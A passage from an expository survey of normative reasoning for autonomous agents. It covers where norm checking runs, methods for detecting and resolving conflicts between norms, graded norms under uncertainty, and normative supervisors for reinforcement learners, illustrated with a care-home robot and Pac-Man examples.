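Agents can track facts and decide which norms apply themselves, or a separate system can do it for them. JaCaMo first ran NPL as part of an organisation that supervised the agents. Yan and colleagues put an NPL engine inside each agent instead, arguing that a central authority becomes impractical in large distributed systems and usually prevents violations outright, which limits what agents can decide for themselves.

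They also extended the language with separate rules for sanctions. In their example, an agent called alice has three seconds to reach a goal. If she fails and isn't in an emergency, a sanction rule creates a fine. The fine can trigger a second norm, which gives another agent, bob, two seconds to collect it. If bob fails, a further rule orders his removal from the system. Because the sanction has its own condition, alice's failure can be a violation without leading to a fine. A care home might likewise want to record every reminder its robot misses, but not file a complaint if the robot was helping a resident who had fallen.

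The best argument for building norms into the agent is that the robot can check a plan before carrying it out. If the robot names a tablet in front of Ben, an outside monitor can report the breach but can't undo it. The robot also has access to the plans it is considering, and it can keep working if the network fails. However, *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) points out that BDI architectures don't limit how long a round of deliberation may take, and lists the effect of performance limits on normative decisions as an open question. A robot that starts reasoning at 08:14 could miss N2's deadline while still working out what N2 requires.

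One kind of outside system is the electronic institution, where agents interact through software that lets through only the messages and actions that the rules allow. Other systems ask a central policy service for permission before they act. Mohajeri Parizi explains that administrators can then change the policy without changing the rest of the system. He considers this suitable for simple, non-conflicting access rules, but not for norms that come from several sources, allow several interpretations, or specify what should happen after an act, as N4 does.

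His dissertation therefore introduces normative advisors, separate programs that hold norms written in the specification language eFLINT. An agent can consult an advisor and still make its own decision. This design suits norms that several agents share, since nobody has to copy them into each agent. Two advisors can also represent different readings of the same regulation.

An outside monitor may also have evidence that the robot lacks, such as corridor camera footage of Ben going into Anna's room. It is better suited to auditing because it can record a breach even if the robot's software is faulty. But the monitor needs access to much of the information N1 is meant to protect, such as what the robot told Anna about her tablets.

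The check on N1 has to run inside the care robot because it must finish before the robot speaks. The home's staffing system should determine who is on duty, since any recorded shift swap reaches it first. If the robot keeps its own copy of the roster, it can go on refusing to talk to Carla after the official record has been corrected. Without a copy, it can't derive that anyone is on duty if the network fails at 08:14, so it has to treat every nurse as a visitor.

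## Finding and settling conflicts between norms, from 2003

At 08:14, with Ben still in his chair, N1 forbids the reminder that N2 requires. Defeasible logic and constrained input/output logic both leave this conflict unresolved. BDI agents such as NoA (2003) can mark a plan as breaking a norm, but somebody still has to decide which norm matters more. A program that settles such conflicts has to detect them, preferably well before 08:14, and needs a defensible way to choose which norm to set aside.

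### Three kinds of overlap

In 1958, the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross sorted conflicts between norms into three kinds. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* uses a version of his scheme, comparing the behaviours covered by two norms that apply in the same situation with incompatible verdicts.

- In a **direct** conflict the behaviours are the same. One norm forbids telling Ben about Anna's tablets and another requires it.
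- In an **indirect** conflict one behaviour entails the other. N1 and N2 conflict in this way, because reminding Anna aloud is one way of discussing her medication.
- In an **intersecting** conflict the behaviours overlap but neither entails the other. "Answer residents' questions" and "don't discuss medication in the corridor" clash only when a resident asks about medication in the corridor.

Researchers in this field do not use "direct" and "indirect" consistently. Santos, Zahn and colleagues, in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, call a conflict direct if a program can find it by comparing the parts of the two norms, and indirect if the program also needs domain knowledge. N1 and N2 conflict indirectly in both senses. A program cannot work out from the symbols "remind" and "discuss" that reminding is a case of discussing, so a designer has to add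 that fact.

Some researchers reserve "conflict" for an obligation that clashes with a prohibition, and call a clash between a permission and a prohibition an inconsistency. An agent facing an inconsistency can always avoid a violation by not using the permission. Under this definition, N1 and N3 don't conflict, because a robot that stays silent in front of Carla breaks neither. A program still has to settle such pairs, or the robot will never talk to a nurse about medication.

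Two obligations can also clash. In *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, Joyce (2020) describes a shop worker who must answer the phone immediately and must also serve customers at the till between 10:00 and 11:00. He can follow both norms for weeks, but they conflict when a customer phones at 10:20 while he is serving another.

### Conflicts that wait for a fact

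N1 and N2 also look compatible as written. They conflict only if a dose is due, somebody else is in the room, and that person stays until the deadline. A designer who checks the norms before switching the robot on doesn't know whether this will happen.

Such a check can report conflicts that never occur. If the home admits no visitors before 10:00 and gives all its medication at 08:00, a program that looks only at the norms will still report a conflict between N1 and N2 over visitors. With enough norms, the designer gets a long list of these false conflicts.

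It can also miss conflicts, because agents create new obligations as they act. Vasconcelos, García-Camino and colleagues (2011), in *Distributed norm management for multi-agent systems*, describe an electronic marketplace where negotiation, contracts, payment and delivery are separate activities, and an act in one can create duties in another. In their example, a warehouse manager called kev may not deliver 25 kg of iron to a client called ann before a certain time. If somebody in the contract activity then signed a deal obliging him to deliver it, he would have a conflict that nobody wrote into the rules. They point out that this can happen even if every agent complies with its norms.

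A third source of error is that programs usually compare norms two at a time. Santos and colleagues report that every detection method in their survey can find only conflicts between two norms. Suppose the care home adds a norm that the robot must not ask visitors to leave. Ben will go if asked, but not otherwise. The robot can then satisfy any two of the three norms:

| Norms it follows | What it does |
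| --- | --- |
| N1 and N2 | asks Ben to leave, then reminds Anna |
| N2 and the new norm | reminds Anna in front of Ben |
| N1 and the new norm | stays silent |

It can't satisfy all three, yet a pairwise check that knew all about Ben would find nothing wrong.

Checking at run time avoids guessing about facts, but it can find a conflict too late for anyone to help. It seems sensible to check before deployment too, when the designer can look for pairs of norms that could conflict and decide what should happen if they do. While running, the robot looks for conflicts the designer didn't foresee. It should start at 08:00, when it can still ask Ben to step outside.

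### The higher, the later and the more specific

Programmers have borrowed three maxims from the courts, which have dealt with contradictory laws for centuries. Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues describe them in *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments* as ways to decide which of two norms takes precedence.

| Maxim | Which norm prevails | Applied to N1 and N2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
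| *lex superior* | the one from the higher authority | no answer, if the privacy officer and the pharmacist have equal rank |
| *lex posterior* | the more recent one | whichever the home adopted last |
| *lex specialis* | the more specific one | depends on what the program compares |

The last entry depends on what the program compares. If it compares behaviours, N2 is more specific, because reminding Anna is a narrow kind of talk about medication. If it compares conditions, neither norm is more specific, because "a dose is due" and "somebody else is present" don't imply each other. So a designer who tells the robot to prefer the more specific norm hasn't yet told it what to do about Ben.

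*Lex posterior* settles this conflict clearly, but for a poor reason. The order in which the pharmacist and the privacy officer filed their paperwork has little to do with whether Ben should hear about Anna's tablets. The maxim makes more sense when one person wrote both norms and changed her mind in between.

The maxims can also contradict each other. An old norm may be more specific than a new one, and the newest norm may come from a junior manager. The designer then has to rank the maxims too, and the ranking can change which norm a robot follows.

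### The heating and the window

Even if the designer has a complete ranking of the norms, it may not determine what the agent should do. The standard example, the order puzzle, has three norms. Here w means that it is winter, h that the heating is on, and o that the window is open.

| Priority | Norm | As a pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (lowest) | in winter, turn on the heating | (w, h) |
| 2 | in winter, keep the window shut | (w, ¬o) |
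| 3 (highest) | if the heating is on, open the window | (h, o) |

*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) applies three procedures to an example in which it is winter and the heating is off, and each procedure gives a different answer.

**Greedy** repeatedly applies the highest-ranked norm whose condition it has already established, skipping any norm that would produce a contradiction. It starts with only w, so it can't yet apply the top norm, which needs h. It applies the second norm and gets ¬o, then applies the lowest norm and gets h. Now the top norm's condition holds, but its conclusion o contradicts ¬o, so greedy skips it. The result is {h, ¬o}, which means turning on the heating and keeping the window shut.

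**Reduction** starts by guessing the answer. It treats the guess as established, removes the condition from every norm whose condition then holds, drops the other norms, and runs greedy on what remains. If greedy returns the guess, the guess stands. With the guess {h, o}, all three conditions hold, so the norms become unconditional demands for h, ¬o and o, with priorities 1, 2 and 3. Greedy takes o first, skips ¬o because it conflicts with o, and then takes h, which matches the guess. The guess {h, ¬o} fails because it also includes h, so it produces the same three demands and greedy again returns {h, o}. The guess {¬o} fails because greedy adds h to it. Reduction's only answer is therefore {h, o}, which means turning on the heating and opening the window.

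**Optimization** first selects norms that the agent can obey together. It goes through the norms from highest to lowest priority and keeps each one that causes no contradiction with those already kept. It keeps (h, o), which produces nothing yet because h isn't established. It then keeps (w, ¬o), which gives ¬o. Adding (w, h) would establish h and then o, which contradicts ¬o, so it drops that norm. From the two norms it kept, it derives {¬o}, which means the agent must keep the window shut but has no duty to turn on the heating.

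Each answer has some merit. Greedy never uses a norm before its condition is established, but it breaks the most important one. Reduction obeys the most important norm but breaks the second most important. Optimization breaks only the least important norm, since the most important one requires nothing while the heating is off.

Joyce describes two rules for ranking arguments that help to explain the first two answers. The argument for opening the window applies the heating norm (priority 1) and then the window norm (priority 3). If an argument is only as strong as its weakest link, this one has strength 1 and loses, as it does under greedy, to the argument for keeping the window shut, which has strength 2. If only the last link counts, it has strength 3 and wins, as it does under reduction.

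If the heating is already on, so that h is a fact, the top norm is triggered from the start and all three procedures give the same result, that the window should be open. The puzzle therefore depends on treating a duty to turn on the heating as if the heating were already on. This is the deontic detachment that caused trouble in Chisholm's example.

This makes greedy unstable for an agent that repeats its loop. On the first pass, the agent turns on the heating and keeps the window shut. On the second pass, the heating being on is already a fact, so the agent opens the window, which reduction would have had it do on the first pass. An agent that uses optimization leaves the heating off and has no reason to change that on the next pass. I think optimization is the better choice when the agent can still avoid creating the problem, but that doesn't follow from the ranking itself.

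In *Prioritized Conditional Imperatives*, Hansen lists the order puzzle among the problems that existing approaches had not resolved satisfactorily, and makes a new proposal. If a designer writes down priorities without choosing a procedure for applying them, whoever writes the code decides part of the robot's behaviour.

### Cutting one norm down to size

The methods described so far either keep a whole norm or drop it. Between 2007 and 2009, Wamberto Vasconcelos, Martin Kollingbaum and Timothy Norman developed an algorithm that removes only the part of a norm that causes the conflict. They call this curtailment.

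In the version by Kollingbaum and colleagues, a norm covers an action with variables, such as deploying a sensor at position (X, Y), and has constraints on the values of those variables. It also has a time of declaration, a start and an end. A prohibition and an obligation conflict if they pass three tests:

1. The two actions unify, meaning that some choice of values makes them identical.
2. Some of those values satisfy the constraints of both norms.
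3. The periods in which the norms are in force overlap.

In their example, one norm requires an agent to deploy a sensor with X between 10 and 50 and Y between 5 and 45. Another forbids deploying it with X between 5 and 60 and Y between 15 and 40. On a map, these are two rectangles that overlap where X is between 10 and 50 and Y is between 15 and 40. The algorithm curtails the prohibition by cutting out the overlap, which leaves two forbidden strips, one with X from 5 to just below 10 and one with X from just above 50 to 60.

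For N1 and N2, the action can be *say(Resident, Listener, Purpose, Time)*, which means the robot says something about a resident's medication within a listener's hearing, for some purpose, at some time. If the room is otherwise empty, the listener is "nobody".

- N1 forbids *say(R, L, P, T)* where L is not "nobody".
- N2, for this dose, requires *remind(anna, L, T)* where T is between 08:00 and 08:15.
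- A domain axiom tells the program that *remind(R, L, T)* amounts to *say(R, L, reminder, T)*.

The algorithm uses the axiom to find indirect conflicts. Here the axiom turns N2 into an obligation to *say(anna, L, reminder, T)*, which unifies with N1's action if R is Anna and P is "reminder". The constraints are compatible, since Ben could be the listener at 08:05. N1 is always in force, so the periods also overlap, and the algorithm finds a conflict.

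The algorithm then looks up a policy to decide which norm to curtail. A policy names a pair of norm patterns and may add a condition. For example, it can curtail a prohibition if a conflicting permission was declared later, a principle known as *lex posterior*. An earlier version of the algorithm always curtailed the prohibition, to leave agents as much choice as possible. In a care home, this would curtail a prohibition that protects privacy whenever it conflicted with another norm.

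Suppose the policy does curtail N1. The program takes each of N2's constraints, negates it, and adds the result to a copy of N1. This gives four narrower bans on talking about medication in front of somebody:

- when the resident isn't Anna;
- when the purpose isn't a reminder;
- before 08:00;
- after 08:15.

All four apply together. The only speech that none of them forbids is a reminder to Anna between 08:00 and 08:15. Ben may hear the reminder, but if he asks what the tablets are for, the robot must not answer. This is much better than dropping N1 altogether, as happened in input/output logic to the combined ban on disclosing Anna's medication and diagnosis.

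The precision depends on how the designer writes the action. If *say* had no argument for purpose, the robot could discuss anything about Anna's tablets for 15 minutes. If it had no argument for time, the exemption would outlast the deadline, because curtailment doesn't change N1's start or end times.

The policy could instead curtail N2. N1's only constraint is that the listener is not "nobody", so the new N2 requires a reminder to Anna between 08:00 and 08:15 with nobody listening. The two norms no longer conflict, but if Ben stays until 08:15, the robot can't give a private reminder and misses its deadline anyway.

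Part of the difficulty is that the algorithm treats every norm, including an obligation, as covering all the values its variables can take. Kollingbaum and colleagues acknowledge that this suits prohibitions and permissions better than obligations, which normally require an action only once, with one suitable value. In the sensor example, the agent could deploy its sensor at X = 30 and Y = 10, which is inside the required rectangle and outside the forbidden one, so there was no real conflict to resolve. Similarly, the program reports a clash between N1 and N2 at 08:00, before it has information on whether anybody is in the room. If it curtails N1 then, the robot may speak in front of Ben straight away, even though he would have left for coffee at 08:05.

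When somebody removes a norm, the algorithm also has to undo the cuts that the norm caused, so it keeps a history of every change. To remove N2's instance after Anna has had her reminder, it goes back to the state just before it added that instance, then adds all the later norms again in order. This restores N1's full scope, but the program may have to replay a long list of changes for each completed reminder.

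### Choosing among many norms at once

Curtailment handles norms two at a time. In *A Coherence Maximisation Process For Solving Normative Inconsistencies*, Criado, Black and Luck object to fixed priority orders, partly because these orders are designed to compare two norms, while an agent may have to choose among several that support and oppose each other. They also doubt that a designer can specify in advance an order that gives acceptable results in every situation.

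In their example, an agent assigns university web pages to two servers, one slow and one fast. It has four norms, each with a score for importance:

| Norm | Importance |
| --- | --- |
| use the server that isn't under maintenance | 1 |
| don't use the fast server | 0.6 |
| an academic's page may use the fast server if the slow one is overloaded | 0.3 |
| use neither server if security is compromised | 0.8 |

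All four norms are triggered because the slow server is under maintenance and overloaded, the page belongs to an academic, and somebody has broken into the system. With a fixed order, the agent would follow the maintenance norm, since it ranks highest, and put the page on the fast server during the attack.

The coherence method uses a graph instead. The maintenance norm and the permission both favour the fast server, so a supporting link of weight 1 connects them, and another connects the two prohibitions. Opposing links of weight 1 connect each norm in the first pair to each norm in the second. The agent then considers every set of norms it might follow and adds up the links that each set satisfies. In the worked example, a supporting link counts if the set includes both norms, and an opposing link counts if it includes exactly one of them. Each norm in the set also adds a small amount based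 on its importance.

Four norms form 15 non-empty sets. The two prohibitions together score 5.57, the two norms in favour of the fast server score 5.43, and the maintenance norm alone scores 2.33. The agent therefore follows the two prohibitions and uses neither server. This is the right decision during an attack, although the chosen set leaves out the most important norm.

The margin is small, however. Both leading pairs get 5 points from the links alone, so only the importance scores separate them. In a full version, the graph also includes the agent's beliefs and desires, so the result can change as the agent becomes more certain about the facts.

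Unlike a fixed order, counting links can let a norm win just because it was entered twice. With one copy each of N1 and N2, the more important norm wins. But suppose a manager enters N1 twice by mistake. The two copies support each other, and each opposes N2. By the arithmetic of the server example, following both copies scores at least 3, while following N2 scores at most 2.33, so N1 wins however unimportant it is.

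The method also accounts for how easy each norm is to comply with, which prevents an agent from choosing a duty it cannot fulfill. But staying silent is nearly always easier than reminding a resident who is hard of hearing, so N1 gets a slight advantage for a reason unrelated to privacy or health.

Finding the most coherent set is NP-complete in general. Criado and colleagues argue that this is manageable because the agent only has to choose among its triggered norms, not among all its beliefs and desires as well. Twenty triggered norms still give about a million possible sets. Faster approximate methods exist for larger problems, and one always satisfies links whose combined weight is at least 0.878 of the maximum possible.

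Joyce uses graph theory to get a quicker method. His MSc dissertation, finished in 2020 and posted online in 2025, represents each norm as a point and draws a line between any two that conflict. A program then colours the points so that no two connected points share a colour. An agent can therefore adopt all the norms of any one colour without conflict.

The most advanced version of the algorithm works as follows:

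1. Colour the graph, using a fast method that may need more colours than strictly necessary.
2. Score each colour, for example by counting how often its norms outrank the norms they conflict with.
3. Take the best colour and add any other norm that conflicts with nothing in it.
4. Adopt these norms in full.
5. Move to the next colour and adopt its norms too, but curtail each one wherever it conflicts with a norm already adopted.
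6. Repeat until no norms remain.

Curtailing has a looser meaning here than in the earlier algorithm. The agent ignores the weaker norm whenever it can follow the stronger norm and that norm applies. An employee who must work from 09:00 to 17:00 and take lunch from 12:00 to 13:00 therefore has to work only before and after lunch. Joyce compares such norms to contrary-to-duty obligations, but the comparison is misleading because an employee who takes lunch has violated nothing.

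For n norms, the running time grows at worst with n³, as long as the colouring takes no longer. The method fits into argumentation theory, a branch of logic that studies which arguments survive attacks from others. If norms are arguments and conflicts are attacks, the norms adopted in step 4 form a complete extension. They don't attack one another, and they include every norm they defend.

This guarantees consistency, but the wrong norms can still win. Suppose the robot also has an unrelated conflict. Its battery is low, so it must recharge, but a resident has fallen, so it must stay with him. The home ranks N2 above N1 and staying above recharging. The program might give one colour to N1 and staying, and another to N2 and recharging. Each colour then contains one norm that should win and one that should lose, so the scores are equal. Whichever colour the program takes first, it settles one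 conflict wrongly. Treating the conflicts separately would have settled both correctly.

Joyce defines *lex posterior* as favouring newer norms, but his formula does the opposite by giving a point to a norm for being older than its opponent.

His tests used random graphs of 16 norms, with 10 trials for each number of conflicts, to match an earlier study by Oren and colleagues. Two simpler versions of the method, which drop the losing norms instead of curtailing them, kept more norms than dropping conflicting norms at random but fewer than the best method in the earlier study. Step 3 increased the number of norms kept when the program scored colours by rank, but in a further test it didn't improve the score for the importance of the norms kept. Tests on random graphs can't show whether a person would agree with the choices. Counting the surviving norms is a weak substitute, because a robot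 that keeps ten trivial duties and drops N1 would score well.

### Karli changes her mind

One person often issues all the norms, a sentence at a time. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, by Taylor Olson, Roberto Salas-Damian and Kenneth Forbus, is about an agent that receives instructions this way. In their example, a woman called Karli first tells an agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she lets it tell her husband about her prescriptions, and later she has children who should know about her health.

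The calculus stores each instruction with its context, the behaviour it covers, its verdict and a time stamp. It never edits or deletes an instruction. Before the agent acts, it works out what Karli currently allows.

This system treats obligations only as permissions. Under the rule "You must share my health conditions with my children", the agent may carry out an existing plan to tell the children, but the rule doesn't make it tell them. The calculus only checks plans that come from elsewhere, so N2 would allow the robot to remind Anna but would never prompt it to do so.

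The main rule uses prohibitive closure, the default under which whatever Karli hasn't allowed is forbidden. An act is permissible if she has stated a permission that covers it, the permission's context holds, and no prohibition defeats the permission. A prohibition that applies in the same context can defeat it in two ways:

- the prohibition came later and covers everything that the permission covers;
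- the prohibition covers the act in question but doesn't cover the whole permission, whichever came first.

Four examples show how this works.

| Karli's instructions | Result |
| --- | --- |
| "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking" | the agent may tell him about prescriptions, but nothing else |
| "You must share my health conditions with my children", and later "Do not share my medical records" | the agent may share nothing, even with the children |
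| "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking", in either order | the agent may share the records, but not her prescriptions with her husband |
| "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband", in either order | the agent may share the records unless this upsets her husband |

The last example is an intersecting conflict, and the prohibition takes precedence wherever the two norms overlap. A stated prohibition always takes precedence unless a later permission falls wholly within it. This tends to keep the agent silent, which suits private information because the agent can still share a fact later but can't take it back once shared.

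Under permissive closure, whatever Karli hasn't forbidden is allowed. The paper considers this default more reasonable for simple acts such as walking or sitting. An act is impermissible if a stated prohibition covers it, unless a later permission that falls within the prohibition defeats it. The paper claims that both defaults resolve conflicts the same way and differ only in cases without any instructions.

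The permissive rule as worded doesn't quite do this. It requires that the later permission fall within the prohibition, but not that the act in question fall within the permission. On a literal reading, permission to tell Karli's husband about her prescriptions would cancel the whole ban on sharing her records, and the agent could tell a stranger her diagnosis. The missing check is easy to add, and the program may well contain it. The paper also defines "subsumes" in the opposite direction from how its proofs use it, so anyone who builds on the calculus should follow the proofs.

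The prohibitive rule also settles Ben's case, but only by the order in which the manager entered the norms, as with N1 and N3. N1 covers everything in N2, so the robot may speak in front of Ben only if the manager entered N2 last. The care home would be unlikely to accept the order of entry as a good reason.

Olson and colleagues built the calculus into SocialBot, a dialogue agent available through Microsoft Teams. Users tell it which foods, drinks and academic topics they like, and who it may share this with. When somebody asks about another user's preferences, SocialBot checks that user's norms.

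They tested it on 1,536 synthetic dialogues, each with two preferences, two instructions and a question from a second user. In one, Plato says he likes juice and soda, forbids SocialBot from sharing his drink preferences with Socrates, and then allows it to share his preferences about juice. Socrates asks what Plato likes, and SocialBot has to answer that it can't say. SocialBot responded correctly in every dialogue.

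This is good evidence that the program applies the rules correctly, but much weaker evidence that the rules match what people mean, because the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves. For example, Plato's second instruction could easily mean that he has changed his mind and Socrates may now know about the juice. The paper also compares the result with guessing among five responses, but chance was never a plausible explanation for the results of a program that follows fixed rules.

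The researchers list several limits. The test covered only one kind of action, sharing preferences. The agent considers only one person's norms at a time, so it couldn't weigh a privacy officer's norm against a pharmacist's, or Anna's wishes against her daughter's. The calculus also needs background knowledge, such as the fact that prescriptions are part of a medical record, to work out which behaviours entail others.

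SocialBot's replies also leak a little information. If it has no information about a preference, it replies that it doesn't know, but if it may not share one, it replies that it can't say. The second reply tells Socrates that Plato has told SocialBot something.

### A late ban against an early duty

In Karli's second example, the ban prevails under the calculus, but lawyers would usually decide the other way. Her instruction about the children is older and more specific than her ban, so *lex posterior* favours the ban and *lex specialis* favours the instruction. Lawyers have a further maxim for this clash, *lex posterior generalis non derogat legi priori speciali* (a later general law does not repeal an earlier special one), under which the children would still be told.

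The difference matters more when the earlier instruction protects someone's health. Suppose that in March Anna instructs the robot to tell any paramedic about her penicillin allergy. In June, after a neighbour asks too many questions, she tells the robot not to discuss her health with anyone. In August she collapses, and a paramedic asks about allergies. Both instructions apply, and the June ban covers everything in the March duty, so the robot is not allowed to answer. If she had given the two instructions in the reverse order, it could have answered.

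When Anna said in June "don't discuss my health with anyone", she was probably thinking about the neighbour. But she could have meant exactly what she said, and a robot that kept making exceptions to her instruction would be hard to trust. The legal maxim rests on the assumption that a legislature knows its earlier laws and would expressly repeal a special one if it wanted to. A resident talking to a robot may not remember what she said in March, so the robot can infer little either way from her silence about paramedics. Olson and colleagues recognise that an agent can only estimate what a person believes from what she has said.

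Neither maxim should decide such a case alone. The robot can detect in June that the new ban would cancel an earlier duty, with the same test it would run in August. It could then ask Anna whether she still wants paramedics to know about her allergy. Answering then would take her a few seconds, whereas in August she may be unable to answer.

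## Uncertain facts and agents that learn, from 2010

The methods for settling conflicts start from a list of triggered norms, and each norm is either on it or not. To make that list, the robot has to treat every statement in its fact base as true, but a reading from a badge reader is only probably right.

### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose the badge reader detects Carla's badge, the roster has her on duty, and the camera shows one person besides Anna. That person asks about Anna's tablets. In cases like this, the person is Carla 80% of the time. In the other 20%, it is a visitor who has picked up her badge. Can the robot rely on N3 and answer?

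It can go wrong in two ways. If it answers a visitor, it discloses private information, at a cost I will call D. If it refuses to answer Carla, she has to work without information she needs, at a cost S. Let p be the probability that the person is Carla. Answering then costs (1 − p)D on average and refusing costs pS, so answering is better when

p > D / (D + S)

The costs below are invented, but they show how much the answer can vary.

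| What the person wants to know | D | S | How sure the robot must be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| what colour the new tablets are | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| whether Anna has had her morning tablets | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| what Anna is taking, before giving her a drug that may interact with it | 10 | 10 | 50% |

At 80% confidence, the robot should answer only the last question. A designer who sets the same confidence level for all three questions will get at least one of them wrong.

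"Right 80% of the time" could also describe the badge reader itself. Suppose it reports a nurse's badge for 80% of nurses and, wrongly, for 20% of visitors. If 30 of every 100 people who come to Anna's room in the afternoon are nurses and the rest are visitors, it reports a badge for 24 nurses and 14 visitors, so a reported badge means a nurse only 63% of the time. Early in the morning, when 90 of every 100 are nurses, a reported badge is right 97% of the time.

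A second reading helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Starting from even odds, two agreeing readings raise the robot's confidence to 94%. But if Ben is wearing Carla's badge, every reading will repeat the same error, so the robot should use another kind of evidence, such as the wearer's voice.

### Norms that hold to a degree

Criado and colleagues first published their n-BDI architecture in 2010. It is a BDI agent whose beliefs, desires and norms all carry numbers between 0 and 1. Their example is a firefighter who must abandon a rescue if it becomes too risky. The agent reasons as follows:

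1. **How important is the norm?** Three experts rate it 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent gives less weight to an expert who disagrees with the others, and arrives at 0.64.
2. **How relevant is it now?** The agent is 50% sure that the rescue is risky and certain that it is acting as a firefighter. It multiplies these by the norm's importance: 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32.
3. **Is it worth obeying?** If the firefighter leaves, it has a 50% chance of surviving. If it stays, it has a 25% chance of saving another victim. It values both lives equally. The agent averages the value of each option's consequences, weighted by their probability, and gets 0.33 for leaving and 0.2 for staying. The difference, 0.13, is its willingness to obey.
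4. **Decide.** If the willingness exceeds a threshold, here 0.05, the agent acquires a desire to leave. The strength of this desire is 0.32 × 0.13, or about 0.04.

In the example, the firefighter then abandons the rescue.

Like the badge calculation, n-BDI takes into account both how sure the agent is and how much is at stake. Oddly, though, relevance affects only the strength of the new desire, not whether the willingness passes the threshold, so a firefighter who is 1% sure of the risk passes as easily as one who is certain.

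Averaging can also have a perverse effect, in which an extra benefit of leaving makes the firefighter stay. Suppose leaving would also certainly save some equipment, worth 0.1 to the agent. Because this benefit is smaller than the others, it lowers the average for leaving from 0.33 to 0.24. The willingness then falls to 0.04, below the threshold, so the firefighter stays in the fire.

A third problem arises when a norm expires. The agent subtracts its certainty that the norm has expired from the norm's relevance. If it is 40% sure that the fire is out, it computes 0.32 − 0.4, replaces the negative result with zero, and drops the norm, although the fire is probably still burning.

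N-BDI has no permissions either. It allows anything that no norm forbids, and Criado and colleagues leave exceptions to other work. A designer would have to write N3 into N1's condition by wording it as "somebody other than Anna and the nurse on duty is present". With the badge reading above, the robot would believe that condition with certainty 0.2.

Criado and colleagues tested the design in simulated burning buildings, on grids between 3 and 10 squares wide. A new fire broke out at every step. They compared a firefighter using the design with one that ignores the norm and one that leaves whenever more than 31% of the surrounding squares are burning.

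| Firefighter | Victims saved, as a share of those it could save | Firefighter survives | Combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ignores the norm | 99.96% | 22.49% | 22.48% |
| fixed risk limit | 80.95% | 79.16% | 63.14% |
| n-BDI, values both lives equally | 87.83% | 76.8% | 66.76% |
| n-BDI, "coward" | 84.22% | 79.8% | 66.17% |
| n-BDI, "brave" | 99.87% | 36.46% | 36.41% |

The improvement over a fixed limit is small, and it may have little to do with graded norms. The n-BDI firefighter also considered its distance from the door and from the nearest victim, which the fixed-limit firefighter did not. A fixed rule that also used those two distances would have been a fairer comparison.

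### When the agent doesn't know how reliable its evidence is

A single number can't distinguish a reader that has been right in half of a thousand tests from one that nobody has tested, because both might get 0.5. In 2017 Vasanth Sarathy, Matthias Scheutz and Bertram Malle instead used intervals from Dempster-Shafer theory, a theory of evidence. The lower end of the interval is how far the evidence supports a statement, and the upper end is how far the evidence leaves it possible. The well-tested reader gets an interval close to [0.5, 0.5], and the untested one gets [0, 1].

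Their system attaches such intervals to norms as well as facts, and learns the norms for each context from what people say about it. Suppose the robot asks ten members of staff whether it may discuss medication at the nurses' station. Six say yes, one says no, and three aren't sure. In a simple version of the method, "discussion is allowed here" gets the interval [0.6, 0.9]. If those three later say no, the interval shrinks to [0.6, 0.6]. It now has no width because no opinions are missing, and its value of 0.6 reflects disagreement among the staff.

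Intervals work well with the cost rule. If answering Carla's question requires 83% confidence, the robot can answer when the whole interval is above 83% and should refuse when the whole interval is below it. If 83% falls inside the interval, more evidence could show whether to answer, so the robot has a reason to look for some before it decides.

### Filtering what a learner may do

A reinforcement learner isn't given plans. It tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually learns which actions pay off. A common method, Q-learning, stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. This is an estimate of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes that action and then acts as well as it can. After each step the agent corrects its estimate:

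Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new situation s′. α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets how much weight future rewards get.

Such an agent will break any norm that costs it reward. In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues connected a learner to a normative supervisor, a separate program that reasons in defeasible deontic logic. Before each action, the supervisor works in four steps:

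1. It translates the current situation into facts, such as the positions of nearby objects.
2. It adds the norms and counts-as rules, plus rules stating that the agent can take only one action at a time.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which actions the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent picks the one with the highest Q value from the rest.

If every action is forbidden, a "lesser evil" module scores each one by how much of the norm system it violates, and the supervisor allows only the least bad.

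The test case was the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze eating pellets while ghosts chase him. After he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared and he can eat them for extra points. In 2019, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues introduced "vegan" Pac-Man, in which he must not eat ghosts. Hatschka and colleagues later replaced SPINdle with their answer set encoding and tried a "vegetarian" game in which only the blue ghost is forbidden.

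*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) expresses the vegan rule indirectly. Pac-Man must be benevolent, eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. The code doesn't explicitly forbid eating the ghost, so the theorem prover has to derive the ban.

### Learning to expect violations

A supervisor that only filters actions intervenes late. Neufeld illustrates this with a car whose usual route crosses private land. The supervisor stops the car at the boundary, so the car has to turn back, although it could have taken another road from the start.

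Neufeld therefore used the theorem prover during training as well. The learner receives a penalty each time it takes an action that the prover can show is forbidden. It tracks these penalties separately from the ordinary reward, in a second set of Q values that estimate how many violations will follow from an action.

It then needs a way to combine the two estimates. Neufeld tried two:

- **Weighted sum.** The learner multiplies the violation estimate by a weight, adds it to the reward estimate, and takes the action with the highest total.
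- **Strict priority.** The learner finds the actions with the fewest expected violations, and among those picks the one with the highest expected reward.

Neufeld proved that the size of the penalty doesn't affect which behaviour has the fewest violations, since doubling the penalty doubles every behaviour's total. But if penalties and reward are combined in a weighted sum, the designer still has to find a weight high enough for the penalties to outweigh the reward.

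The first test used a 5 × 3 grid with one ghost. Pac-Man gained 500 points for winning, lost 500 for being eaten, and gained 200 for eating the ghost. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000. The weighted sum and strict priority learned the same behaviour, so they share a row in the table.

| Agent | Supervisor during play? | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
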